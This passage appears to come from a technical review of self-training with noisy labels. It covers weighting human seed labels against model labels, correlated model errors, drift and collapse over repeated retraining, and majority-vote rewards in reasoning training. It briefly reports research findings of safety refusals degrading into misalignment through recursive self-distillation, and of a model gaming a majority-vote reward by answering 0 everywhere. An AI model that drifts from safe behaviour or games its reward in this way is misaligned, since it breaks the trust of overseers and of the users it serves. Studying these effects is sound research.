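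A representative set with some wrong labels may be better than a cleaner set of easy cases. *Set a Thief to Catch a Thief* (2025) compared two ways of guiding a reweighting method without human-verified labels. One used a validation set that still contained wrong labels. The other used examples a rule had selected as probably clean because they had a low loss or agreed with their neighbours. The noisy set gave better results across several kinds of label error. Such rules tend to select easy, typical examples, which may explain why the cleaner labels were less useful.

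## When a trusted label may be overruled

Methods that check a model's labels against trusted human labels treat every disagreement as the model's mistake. Sometimes the human label is wrong, and a self-training loop that can never correct it will train on the error in every round. Letting the loop correct human labels is difficult because the evidence against them usually comes from the model whose own labels are in doubt.

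### How often human labels are wrong

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in the test sets of ten standard collections of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five crowd workers checked each flagged item, or each item in a random sample when too many were flagged. The researchers estimate that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across the ten test sets, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10% for sketches.

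These estimates are lower bounds, because the crowd workers saw only flagged items. When experts checked both flagged and unflagged ImageNet photographs, the estimated error rate rose from 6% to about 20%. More than half of the errors they found among unflagged photographs were in photographs that fitted two labels, so the original label was incomplete rather than false. The experts initially disagreed with one another on 23% of the photographs.

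Sometimes there is no single right label. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used items on which 100 people had judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Everyone agreed on some items, but on others the votes split almost evenly three ways. Preference data, in which annotators choose the better of two answers, may have the same problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three leading models from different companies on such choices. The models matched the reference labels on 92% of pairs in one collection but only 71% in another, which covers safety. The lower figure could mean that the models judged badly or that other people would have disagreed with the reference labels.

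A model's labels can be accurate enough that its disagreement with a trusted label is worth considering. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared human and model labels for detecting hate speech on TikTok. For three of the four base models tested, 25,000 labels from a language model, costing $29, produced a better classifier than human labels costing $316. But classifiers trained on labels from two language models made 11–39% of their errors with confidence above 0.90, compared with 2–14% for classifiers trained on human labels. High confidence is therefore weaker grounds for overruling a trusted label when the classifier was trained on model labels.

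### What a dissenting label is worth

Suppose a photograph is equally likely to show a cat or a fox. Each labeller i is right with probability p_i, whichever animal it is, and their errors are independent. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it is a fox are

P(fox)/P(cat) = Π p_i/(1 − p_i) over the "fox" labels × Π (1 − p_i)/p_i over the "cat" labels

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so each label adds a weight to its own side:

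w = ln(p/(1 − p))

The side with the larger total weight is more likely to be right. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits this rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who published it in 1982. A human who is right 90% of the time has a weight of ln 9 = 2.20, and a model that is right 80% of the time has a weight of ln 4 = 1.39. A labeller who guesses at random has a weight of zero.

| Labels on the photograph | Odds that the human is right | Probability |
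|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 9 | 90% |
| One model disagrees | 9/4 | 69% |
| Two independent models disagree | 9/16 | 36% |
| Two models disagree, the second repeating the first | 9/4 | 69% |

Two independent objections are enough to overrule this human, but repeating a single objection any number of times is not. Most real cases fall in between. Suppose the second model copies the first with probability c and otherwise labels independently, which makes c the correlation between their errors. If both disagree with the human, the odds that the human is right are

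(9/4) · (0.2 + 0.8c)/(0.8 + 0.2c)

These odds exceed one whenever c is above 0.22, so even modest copying saves the human label.

Measured correlations are often higher than that. Kohli found an average of 0.39 among nine models from seven companies, and at that level the human would be right with probability 57%. Hossain and colleagues found 0.21 among ten judges, made by giving five small open models two prompts each, and 0.56 among the three leading models, even though different companies trained them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that more accurate models share more of their errors.

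Both papers convert an average correlation ρ among n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kohli's nine models count as about 2.2 independent models, and adding more models with the same correlation, ρ, could not raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

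Successive versions of one model should be even less independent. Hossain and colleagues trained two copies of a model that differed only in the random numbers used in training, and adding the second copy raised n_eff by just 0.11. In a self-training loop, each version also learns from the previous version's labels, so ten rounds in a row that label a seed photograph "cat" probably count as little more than one objection. The independence of dissenting labels matters much more than their number. Labels from a different kind of model may be more independent, since the average error correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07.

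### Estimating accuracy without the right answers

The log-odds rule requires each labeller's accuracy. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate it from the labels alone, using the expectation-maximisation procedure that Nigam and colleagues applied to documents. *DAiSEE* (2016) and *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describe the steps:

1. Guess each item's true class from the labels it received.
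2. Estimate θ_m(k, j), the chance that labeller m answers j when the true class is k. This is the share of items in class k that m labelled j, counting each item by its current probability of belonging to k.
3. Recompute each item's probabilities. The probability of class k is proportional to π_k · Π θ_m(k, the label m gave), where π_k is the estimated share of items in class k.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

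This can work because accurate, independent labellers agree more often than inaccurate ones. With two equally common classes and errors equally likely in both, the agreement rate between labellers a and b satisfies

2 · agreement − 1 = (2p_a − 1)(2p_b − 1)

Three labellers give three such equations, which is enough to find their three accuracies. For example, if a human agrees with each of two models on 74% of items and the models agree with each other on 68%, solving the equations gives an accuracy of 90% for the human and 80% for each model.

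*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls independence, given the true label, the key assumption of the method. If the two models share errors, they agree more often, and the equations attribute the extra agreement to accuracy:

| Correlation between the two models' errors | Estimated accuracy of the human | Estimated accuracy of each model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.39 | 81% | 89% |
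| 1 | 74% | 100% |

At the average correlation Kohli measured, the method roughly swaps the human's accuracy with the models'. It would then overrule the human whenever both models disagreed with the human's label. If the second model repeats the first, the method rates both models as perfect.

Kohli tested Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-based weights on real panels. Even with access to the correct labels, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy of independent voters. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proposes modelling the dependence between judges directly, to avoid over-counting their agreement.

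Human seed labels can anchor the estimates of each labeller's accuracy. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) ran the method on labels from two language models, starting from 400 human labels. The human labels were essential because two labellers have only one agreement rate, which isn't enough to determine two accuracies. But they set only the starting point, and later iterations could move away from it. Hossain and colleagues instead recommend using a small trusted set to measure both the judges' accuracy and their shared errors.

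*CROWDLAB* (2022) describes a variant that treats a classifier's predictions as those of one more annotator. In a self-training loop, some of the classifier's agreement with the human annotators comes from training on their seed labels. That agreement would make both look more accurate than they are.

### Seeds that can change and seeds that cannot

*Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (Yarowsky, 1995) lets self-training revise its seed labels. To separate living plants from factories, Yarowsky first labelled every "plant" near "life" as living and every one near "manufacturing" as a factory, which covered 188 of 7,538 occurrences. As training continued, better clues replaced the seed words at the top of the classifier's list of rules. When each sense had several seed words, one chosen to indicate living plants could end up indicating factories. Yarowsky argues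 that a few misleading seed words do little harm if most of the others are consistent.

Some wrong clues can still become entrenched. To counter this, Yarowsky widened the stretch of text the classifier considers and varied the confidence threshold at random. Careful choice of seeds also helped, with average accuracy rising from 90.6% with one seed word per sense to 95.5% when a person spent a few minutes choosing seed words from a list.

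Abney makes the opposite choice and uses indelible seeds, whose labels never change. In Abney's analysis, the loop reduces the total cross-entropy between the labels and the classifier's predictions. If every label could change, the loop could bring that total to zero by labeling every instance of "plant" as a factory with complete confidence. Fixed seeds from both classes rule out this solution.

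Nobody had checked Yarowsky's 188 seed labels one by one, so there was good reason to let the model correct them. A label that an expert has verified should be harder to overrule.

### Mixing the label with the prediction

Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, replace each label y with a mixture of the label and the model's current prediction ŷ:

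target = β·y + (1 − β)·ŷ

The prediction ŷ can be a hard or soft self-label. Ju and colleagues' graph method uses a similar mixture with a separate β for each seed.

Hard mixing strengthens whichever label already has a majority among similar examples. In the earlier example, 40% of the near-identical foxes are labelled "cat", and ordinary training settles at a 0.4 probability of "cat". With hard mixing and β = 0.8, the model's top class is "fox", so each wrong label becomes 0.8 "cat" and 0.2 "fox", and the probability of "cat" falls to 0.32. But if 60% of the labels are wrong, the top class is "cat", and mixing raises the probability of "cat" from 0.6 to 0.68.

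Reed and colleagues found that β = 0.8 worked best for hard mixing and 0.95 for soft mixing on handwritten digits with deliberately corrupted labels. On photographs of faces labelled by emotion, hard mixing raised accuracy from 85.3% to 86.8%. In detecting people in photographs, where annotators had left many people unmarked, average precision rose from 30.9% to 44.6%. Omissions are probably easier to correct than other errors, because the same training set contains many similar people whom annotators did mark. On a task with 200 kinds of object, the score rose only from 39.8% to 40.3%. The researchers warn that too much scepticism towards the labels could produce a "delusional agent".

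### Confident learning

Mixed targets change every label a little. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, instead try to identify which labels are wrong and remove them before the final training:

1. Split the data into parts, and predict each part with a model trained on the others. No model then judges a label it has trained on.
2. For each class j, set a threshold t_j equal to the average probability of j among the items labelled j.
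3. Count an item labelled i as probably belonging to class j if its probability for j is at least t_j. If several classes qualify, choose the most probable.
4. Use these counts to estimate how many items of each class carry each wrong label, then remove that many of the most doubtful items.
5. Train a new model on the rest, giving extra weight to classes that lost many items.

Each class has its own threshold because the model may be more confident about some classes than others. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 for cats and 0.6 for foxes. If a photograph is labelled "cat" but the model gives "fox" a probability of 0.65, it counts as a probable fox. If a photograph is labelled "fox" and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.8, it does not count as a probable cat, because the model usually gives cats a higher probability than that.

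Confident learning needs no trusted labels. But like Gold Loss Correction, it assumes that the chance of each error depends only on the true class, so it also has difficulty with errors that depend on the photograph.

### How often the correction is right

The 2021 study of test sets used confident learning to flag labels, so its human checks also show what automatic relabelling would have done. The workers saw both the original label and the model's suggestion, and a majority of the five decided each case:

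| Dataset | Flagged labels checked | Original label upheld | Only the model's label confirmed | Both, neither or no majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5,440 | 46% | 26% | 27% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 74% | 14% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 80% | 7% | 13% |
| QuickDraw sketches | 2,500 | 25% | 42% | 33% |
| IMDB film reviews | 1,310 | 45% | 13% | 42% |

On CIFAR-10, automatic relabelling would have corrected 18 labels and spoiled 221. It would have corrected more labels than it spoiled on only one of these five datasets, the sketches. The flags still helped direct human attention. In the expert review of ImageNet, flagged labels were 2.6 times as likely to be wrong as unflagged ones.

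In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), Nahum, Calderon and colleagues asked four language models whether a text was consistent with its source, and averaged their probabilities over several prompts. Two of the researchers then reviewed the cases where the models disagreed with the original label, without seeing either answer. They sided with the models in 28% to 62% of disputes, depending on the dataset. In disputes where the models' confidence exceeded 95%, the original label was wrong more than two-thirds of the time. Removing or reversing disputed training labels improved fine-tuned models' performance by up to 4%.

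These language models were not trained on the disputed labels, so their disagreements with them were probably more independent than a self-training model's would be. Even so, the original label was more often right on three of the four datasets. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reports a similar pattern in 46 disputed items. Most of the disagreements came from the models' mistakes, though many came from annotators' mistakes.

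### Which seeds the model disputes

Automatic correction works best on random labelling errors, because correctly labelled neighbours contradict them. The same is true of the leave-one-out filter, and of label spreading once α is high enough to overrule a lone seed.

A correctly labelled but unusual seed can look like a labelling error. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller examined some correct labels that confident learning had flagged, including one for a photograph of only part of an old sewing machine and one for an airplane seen from inside the cockpit. Suppose the model has learnt to call every animal in snow a cat, and four of the 100 seeds are foxes in snow. It will dispute all four, perhaps with high confidence. If the loop then relabels them, it removes the only human evidence that animals in snow aren't always cats, and the next version of the model will be more confident in the mistake.

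A model can also agree with a wrong seed label, in which case no dispute arises. Of 34 image classifiers, the one that best matched ImageNet's original labels on the mislabelled photographs ranked 29th after reviewers corrected those labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller suggest that larger models learn the annotators' systematic errors as well as the intended classes. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) likewise found that the CIFAR-10 errors that confident learning flagged did not match those that people recognised.

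### Asking a second person

A safer rule lets the model question a seed but leaves the decision to another person. If a person who is 90% accurate labels 100 seeds with two possible classes, and a model that is 80% accurate makes independent errors, the model will dispute about 8 of the 10 wrong seeds and 18 of the 90 right ones. Letting the model decide would raise the number of wrong seeds from 10 to about 20. If a second, equally accurate person decides the 26 disputes independently, about 5 wrong seeds remain.

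The log-odds rule also gives the probability that each decision is right. If the second person confirms the seed, the seed has a 95% chance of being right. If the second person agrees with the model, the model's label has an 80% chance of being right, which is enough to change the seed but may justify a third opinion.

These figures depend on the second person judging independently. Nahum and colleagues hid both earlier labels from their reviewers. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a paper on annotating speakers' attributes from text, annotators saw the model's answer only after giving their own, to avoid anchoring them to it. An expert then settled the remaining disagreements. A second opinion also adds little when both people share a misconception, as they may on tasks too hard for human annotators.

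The pattern of disagreements can also help the reviewer. If the model's label differs from the trusted label on only one of many fox photographs, the cause is probably a labelling slip or an odd photograph. If the labels differ on every photograph of a fox in snow, either the labelling instructions are wrong or the model is missing a distinction. In that case, the reviewer should examine the whole group before changing any label in it.

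## What the weight does over many rounds

In a self-training loop, an uncorrected mistake from one round becomes a training label in the next. Choosing the best trust weight for a single round doesn't account for this. Over many rounds, the weight also determines how far the model drifts before the human labels stop it.

### Where drift stops

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows the effect. Let e(t) be the model's error after round t, such as the amount by which it overestimates the share of cats in a collection. Each round of self-labelling adds a bias b. The seeds, which have a bias s of their own, pull the model back with trust weight w:

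e(t+1) = (1 − w)·(e(t) + b) + w·s

With no seeds (w = 0), the error grows by b every round. With any larger w, it settles at the value that the formula leaves unchanged:

e* = s + (1 − w)·b/w

Each round closes a share w of the remaining distance to e*. If b is 0.02, the seeds are unbiased and the error starts at zero, the results are:

| Trust weight | Error after 10 rounds | Final error |
|---|---|---|
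| 0 | 0.20 | no limit |
| 0.01 | 0.19 | 1.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A share cannot be wrong by more than 1, so at w = 0.01 the error never reaches the predicted 1.98, and the drift continues until something other than the seeds stops it. A trust weight of 0.01 is roughly what 100 seeds get among 10,000 self-labels when every label counts the same. To keep the final error from this source at or below a limit E, w must be at least b/(b + E). For b = 0.02 and E = 0.01, w must be at least two-thirds.

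Raising w doesn't reduce the error caused by the seeds' bias, s. If the labelling instructions make annotators overstate the share of cats by 0.05, the final error is 0.23 at w = 0.1, 0.07 at w = 0.5 and 0.05 at w = 1, and the seeds account for 0.05 of the error in each case. The seeds contribute only w·s in a single round, but the model carries most of that into the next round, and over many rounds the contributions add up to s.

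Assuming a constant b is probably too optimistic, because a model with more errors may also make new ones faster. If each round adds b + g·e(t), the seeds stop the drift only if w is above g/(1 + g), which is about 0.09 for g = 0.1. The equation also applies the seeds' correction equally to every error, but real seeds mostly correct errors on items similar to themselves.

### Semantic drift in NELL

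Researchers first encountered this problem in programs that build word lists from text. Such a program might start with a few city names, extract a phrase that often precedes them, such as "mayor of", and use that phrase to find more cities, which lead to more phrases. A bad phrase brings in bad names, which bring in more bad phrases. This is usually called *semantic drift*, and Carlson and colleagues cite work on it from 1999.

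NELL's precision fell from 90% in the first third of the run to 57% in the last, so its error rate rose by about three-quarters of a percentage point per round. Four components proposed facts, and NELL accepted a fact if one component gave it a probability above 0.9 or if several proposed it with less confidence. It never removed an accepted fact, which amounts to hard clamping for self-labels.

Requiring agreement between components was supposed to catch errors, and more than half of the accepted beliefs had support from several components. But components sometimes made the same mistake. With the internet cookies, one component learnt the phrase "X are enabled in" from the accepted baked good "cookies" and used it to propose "persistent cookies" as a baked good. Another component supported the proposal because it had learnt that phrases ending in "cookies" are usually baked goods.

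The drift was very uneven. Judges checked 25 beliefs from each third of the run for each of seven categories and seven relations. Precision for scientists was 96%, 100% and 100%, while for card games it was 40%, 20% and 0%, largely because casino spam supplied entries such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list". Card games also rose from 6% of the new beliefs in the seven categories in the first third to 38% in the last. Part of the overall fall in precision may therefore reflect a change in what NELL was collecting, and no single b describes the whole system.

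People intervened little during these rounds. After every tenth round, they spent a few minutes approving or rejecting inference rules NELL had proposed, and they approved 92%. The component that used these rules supplied less than 1% of the accepted beliefs on its own, so the human checks had little effect on the components that supplied most of the errors. Carlson and colleagues planned to allow 10 to 15 minutes of human guidance a day.

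*Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) describes a later version of NELL that held over 80 million beliefs, removed old incorrect ones, and learnt from labels people contributed through its website. It also had over a million constraints linking its tasks, such as the rule that a beverage cannot be a city. The 2010 version already used some constraints like this. They let a seed for one category serve as a counterexample for others, so a human label affects more categories without any change in its weight.

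### Models retrained on their own output

Most of the theory on repeated retraining is about models that learn from whole examples, such as sentences or images, generated by an earlier model. The results apply only partly to self-labels. A self-labelling loop keeps its real inputs, so unusual photographs stay in the training set even when their labels are wrong. Many of the results also assume that the model samples its outputs from its own probabilities, which adds noise but no bias. A loop that keeps only the model's top predictions adds bias as well.

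Noise alone is enough to cause drift. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, treat retraining as a random walk. Suppose each round estimates the mean of a bell curve with variance 1 from n samples, and the next round draws its samples from the same curve centered on that estimate. Every round adds 1/n to the variance of the estimate, so after T rounds the variance is T/n. After 100 rounds the typical error is ten times what it was after the first, whereas the error from a constant bias in each round would be a hundred times as large.

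Larger generated samples slow the random walk. If the sample size doubles every round, the variance never exceeds 2/n. Xu and colleagues show that the sample must grow faster than linearly with the number of rounds, and even faster if the estimates are substantially biased.

In the same setting, language models lose variety at a predictable rate. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple model that learns the probability of each next word from n samples of its predecessor's output. The chance that two words drawn from the model differ shrinks on average by a factor of 1 − 1/n per round. With n = 100, it halves in 69 rounds. Eventually the model produces only one word, and the chance that it is a given word equals that word's original probability. If "fox" had a probability of 0.3, 30% of such loops would end up producing only "fox". Training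 on the output of several recent models delays this outcome but doesn't prevent it.

### Reusing one set of seeds

Keeping the original human data in every round prevents this kind of collapse, but the accidents of that one sample remain. Take the bell-curve example again, with n human samples that return in every round and n new samples from the latest model. Measure squared error relative to that of the human samples alone. It settles at

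1 + (1 − w)²/(1 − (1 − w)²)

The 1 is the sampling error of the seeds, which remains in full, like the bias s in the drift formula. The second term is the noise that the generated samples add. The total is 1.33 at w = 0.5 and 5.26 at w = 0.1, and it never falls below 1. He, Xu and Cheng (2025) give the general reason in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*: all the generated samples derive from the same human samples, so they cannot contain more information than the human samples do. Self-training on real photographs can avoid this limit, because the unlabelled photographs are new data and how they cluster may add information.

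He and colleagues describe two earlier results on keeping the original data. Bertrand and colleagues (2024) combined a fixed real dataset with output from the latest model and showed that the loop remains stable if the share of synthetic data is small. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) kept the real data and the synthetic data from every earlier round, and showed that the error stays bounded however long the loop runs.

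The second result holds even though the share of real data, and so the trust weight, falls towards zero, because each new batch also has less influence. In the bell-curve example with equal batches, the batch added in round t shifts the average by 1/t of its noise. The relative squared error is therefore 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which approaches π²/6, or about 1.64.

This protection is weaker against bias, because accumulating self-labels would slow a systematic drift but not stop it. If every new batch is off by a further b, the error grows by b/2, then b/3, then b/4. The total rises slowly but has no upper limit. For b = 0.02, the error is about 0.08 by the hundredth round, compared with nearly 2 if each round replaced all earlier data.

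For a fixed real dataset, Seddik and colleagues prove a bound that doesn't grow with the number of rounds. However, it guarantees that later models stay very close to the first only when there is exponentially less synthetic data than real data. That condition is probably much stricter than necessary, since the error in the bell-curve example stays finite at any positive weight. In a test on Shakespeare's text, a small language model kept moving away from the first model when it trained only on generated text, but remained stable when the researchers mixed in real text.

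Their simulations also showed drift without collapse. When they held the real data at 100 samples and added more synthetic data, the distance from the first model grew but variety stayed roughly constant.

### Collecting fresh seeds in every round

Collecting new human labels in each round changes the calculation, because their random errors average out over time. He et al. study a loop that collects n fresh human samples per round, adds m samples from the previous model, and then discards both. They suggest this could happen when privacy law limits how long a company may keep personal data.

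Take n = m, and let V be the final squared error of the estimated mean, relative to that of one fresh batch alone. The fresh batch contributes an error of 1, weighted by w². The generated batch contributes the previous model's error V, plus 1 for its own sampling noise, weighted by (1 − w)². In the long run the error is the same from one round to the next, so

V = w² + (1 − w)²·(V + 1)

Solving for V gives

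V = (w² + (1 − w)²) / (1 − (1 − w)²)

The best w follows from the single-round rule for combining two unbiased estimates. Their variances are 1 and V + 1, so the fresh batch should get a weight of (V + 1)/(V + 2). Substituting this into the first equation gives V = w, so w² + w = 1 and w is about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio.

The relative error at that weight is also 0.618, compared with 0.667 when all samples are weighted equally and 1 for fresh data alone. The exact weight matters little, but setting it too low does more harm than setting it too high. The error is 0.83 at w = 0.9 and 1.89 at w = 0.2. Below w = 1/3, the team would get a lower error by using only the fresh data.

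Writing k for n/m, the best weight for unequal batches is

w = (√(k² + 4k) − k)/2

and the relative error at that weight again equals w:

| Generated samples per fresh one | Best trust weight | Best per-label ratio | Error at best weight | Error if all count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 1.6 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 3.7 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 10.5 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The previous model here retains information from earlier human batches. A larger generated sample captures that information more precisely, so the sample should get more total weight, although each example in it should get less.

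The same formula holds for several kinds of regression when the batches are large. In logistic regression, the inputs come from the real distribution and the model labels each one at random according to its own probabilities. This is the case in the theory closest to self-labelling. He and colleagues tested the result on census records, treating a model fitted to the full dataset as the truth. After 100 rounds with equal batches, the error was lowest near w = 0.62.

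The golden-ratio weight is best only if the weight stays constant and the team can't keep its old human data. Keeping all the human data is better where possible, since ten rounds of labels together have a relative error of 0.1. He and colleagues show that adapting the weight to the planned number of rounds can recover most of this advantage, if the generated batches are large enough.

The theory also leaves out bias in the self-labels. Suppose the team collects 100 fresh labels per round to estimate the share of foxes, and the model labels 10,000 other photographs. Without bias, the best trust weight is 0.10. If each round of self-labelling also adds a bias of 0.02, the final bias at that weight is 0.19 by the drift formula, and the squared error is about 15 times that of the fresh labels alone. Minimising the two sources of error together gives a weight of about 0.55. The squared error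 is then about half that of the fresh labels alone, so the self-labels still help, but only at a trust weight much higher than 0.10.

### What retraining does to confidence

Sumit and colleagues retrained a language model for five rounds, and it became more confident but no more accurate. In each round, the model answered the same 3,000 trivia questions and then trained on its own answers. The standard version used no human answers, so its trust weight was zero.

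Training a model on its own labels does not always raise its confidence. Suppose the classifier gives the photograph a 0.6 probability of "cat", and the loop draws the hard label at random from the model's probabilities. The label is "cat" with probability 0.6, which pushes the "cat" score up by 0.4, and something else with probability 0.4, which pushes the score down by 0.6, so the average push is zero.

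Two common settings upset this balance. The model trained on each answer twice, which pulled it towards that answer, and a sampling rule removed the least likely words when it generated answers. The entropy of its word predictions fell by 60% over four rounds, with an average of 79.5% kept per round. Turning off the sampling rule raised the share kept per round to 85.6%, and training on each answer once raised it to 94.4%. With both changes the entropy stayed flat, although the researchers ran that version only once.

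They then compared several remedies, running each three times. The second column below gives the gap between confidence and accuracy after five rounds, for a model that started with no gap. The third gives the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, which was 0.711 at the start.

| Training method | Confidence minus accuracy | Correct answer ranked above wrong one |
|---|---|---|
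| Standard | +0.049 | 0.704 |
| Training on each answer once | −0.017 | 0.727 |
| Bonus for spread-out predictions | 0.000 | 0.715 |
| Skipping words predicted with over 90% confidence | −0.019 | 0.714 |
| Less weight on confidently predicted words (focal loss) | −0.132 | 0.742 |
| Two randomly drawn answers per question | −0.069 | 0.742 |
| Half of the answers replaced by reference answers | −0.190 | 0.720 |

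Accuracy was between 56% and 57% with every method. The first three remedies kept confidence close to accuracy without clearly improving the ranking. The focal loss and the second answer improved the ranking but left the model underconfident.

The method in the last row is the closest to adding seeds. Its trust weight is 0.5 when counted by answers. It moved the model's confidence from slightly above its accuracy to far below it, without making the model more accurate. In a single run with a quarter of the answers replaced, confidence was 0.139 below accuracy. A weight that prevents collapse can therefore still leave the model's confidence far from its accuracy.

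Most of this error is easy to remove. In every round, Sumit and colleagues rescaled the model's probabilities until their average entropy on unlabelled questions matched that of the calibrated starting model. This lowered the average gap between confidence and accuracy, measured across confidence levels, from 0.192 to 0.074 for the model trained on half reference answers. The initial calibration needs some labels, but rescaling in later rounds needs no new ones.

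In a single run, training on the more confident half of the answers left the model overconfident by 0.046, compared with −0.003 for a random half. Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own majority vote carries a similar risk.

### One weight, several kinds of drift

The same trust weight can limit one kind of drift but do little about another. In *Sampler Drift and Learning Error in Self-Distilled Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Han (2026) studied models that fill in several words at a time, choosing each independently of the others chosen in the same step. This weakens the dependence between words in the generated text, and a model trained on that text learns the weaker dependence.

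Han's theory has the same structure as the drift formula. Suppose one round multiplies the dependence between two words by ρ, and a share λ of each training set is real data. If the dependence is weak to begin with, the fraction of it that survives in the long run is

λ / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − ρ))

For ρ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, about 91% survives. Without real data, none does.

Han then retrained LLaDA-8B, an open model of this type, on its own answers to school mathematics questions for four rounds. A measure of dependence between words fell from 10.0 to 2.6 in one run and to 3.5 in another. When half of each training set was "real" data, it fell only to 7.3, as expected from the theory.

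But the model also learnt to end its answers too early. The average position of the marker that ends an answer fell from 199 to 47 and 32 in the two runs without real data, and to 61 in the run with it. Making half the data real did little to stop this second drift. In the first round, about half of the shift came from training itself rather than from choosing words in parallel, and Han could not explain why. The real-data result comes from one run, and the original model had generated the "real" answers one word at a time, so the result is only indirect evidence about human labels.

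Drift can also appear on inputs that the loop never trains on. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek (2026) started with a model that refused harmful requests and trained it to match the predictions it made when given a harmless extra cue. Each trained model then became the teacher for the next round. The answers used for training were safe, yet the model's responses to a range of harmful requests became increasingly misaligned. The same happened when feedback from a simulated, well-meaning user replaced the cue. Human labels confirming that the training answers were safe would have agreed with the model's own output, so giving them more weight would probably not have stopped the drift.

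## Language models trained on a few verified answers and many self-voted ones

Developers often train language models by rewarding good answers. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the model answers each question several times, a program compares each final answer with a known correct one, and training makes the matching answers more likely. The known answers are seed labels, which are expensive to collect in fields such as medicine and finance. When a question has no seed label, developers can take a vote among the model's answers. The most common answer becomes the self-label, and training rewards every answer that agrees with it.

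### How a wrong majority wins

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12, and ten attempts produce 15 six times, 12 three times and 9 once. GRPO, a widely used training method, gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0 and subtracts the average reward of the ten. The result is the push on that attempt. (The standard version also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the size of the pushes but not their direction.)

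| Final answer | Attempts | Push on each, verified answer | Push on each, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| 12 | 3 | +0.7 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 1 | −0.3 | −0.6 |

The vote makes the wrong answer more likely and the right one less likely. If seven of the next ten attempts give 15, the vote raises the probability of 15 again, and this continues until all ten agree. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

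Even a verified answer teaches the model nothing if all ten attempts are wrong, because every reward is 0 and so is the average. Giving that question more weight doesn't help, since its effect on the model is still zero. In a batch of 256 questions from *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, the model's 16 attempts were all right or all wrong on 92 of them, so it learned nothing from the verified answers to those questions.

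The ten-attempt example also leaves out the other questions in the batch. Training on each question changes the same parameters, and at practical batch sizes a question's own attempts account for less than 1% of the change in its answers. In the same paper, training on the votes for the whole batch made correct answers more likely on 82% of 76 questions whose majority answer was wrong, at least for a small step.

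How far the wrong votes cancel depends on how similar their effects are. For a large batch, the error in the direction of training, relative to the size of the correct update, approaches

ε · (s_e/s_g) · √(ρ_e/ρ_g)

Let ε be the share of questions whose majority answer is wrong. The typical sizes of the error and the correct update on one question are s_e and s_g, and ρ_e and ρ_g measure how closely the errors and the correct updates, respectively, align across questions. Suppose ε is 0.3, s_e equals s_g and ρ_g is 0.02. If the errors are unrelated, ρ_e is zero and the total error vanishes as the batch grows. If ρ_e is 0.045, the error stays at 0.45 of the correct update, however large the batch.

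The experiments fit this account. Flipping up to 30% of the correct rewards at random left the direction of training intact, while flipping the same share by a rule based on answer length changed it. But these results cover only single updates. Over a full run, the model trained on verified answers still ended ahead.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) predicts that voting will help as long as the majority is more accurate than a single attempt, but training can destroy that advantage. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science questions by majority vote. By step 846, its final answer to every question was 0. On one chemistry problem, its reasoning reached the correct 68.4 grams, but it still answered 0 and earned the full reward because all its attempts agreed. This is an extreme case of a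 shared error, since answering 0 earns a reward on every question.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) found that voting accuracy fell sharply during majority-vote training of three Qwen models. Accuracy stayed stable when the training also used rephrased questions and rewarded agreement between answers to the original and rephrased versions.

### Adding verified answers to the mix

The simplest remedy is a mixed reward, in which an attempt earns 1 if it matches the verified answer or, when there is none, the majority answer. In *TRAPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, with 1,000 verified questions and 3,000 unlabelled ones. Every question counted equally, so the per-label ratio was 1 and the trust weight was 0.25.

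They also tested their own method, TraPO, which uses the verified questions to decide which self-labels to trust:

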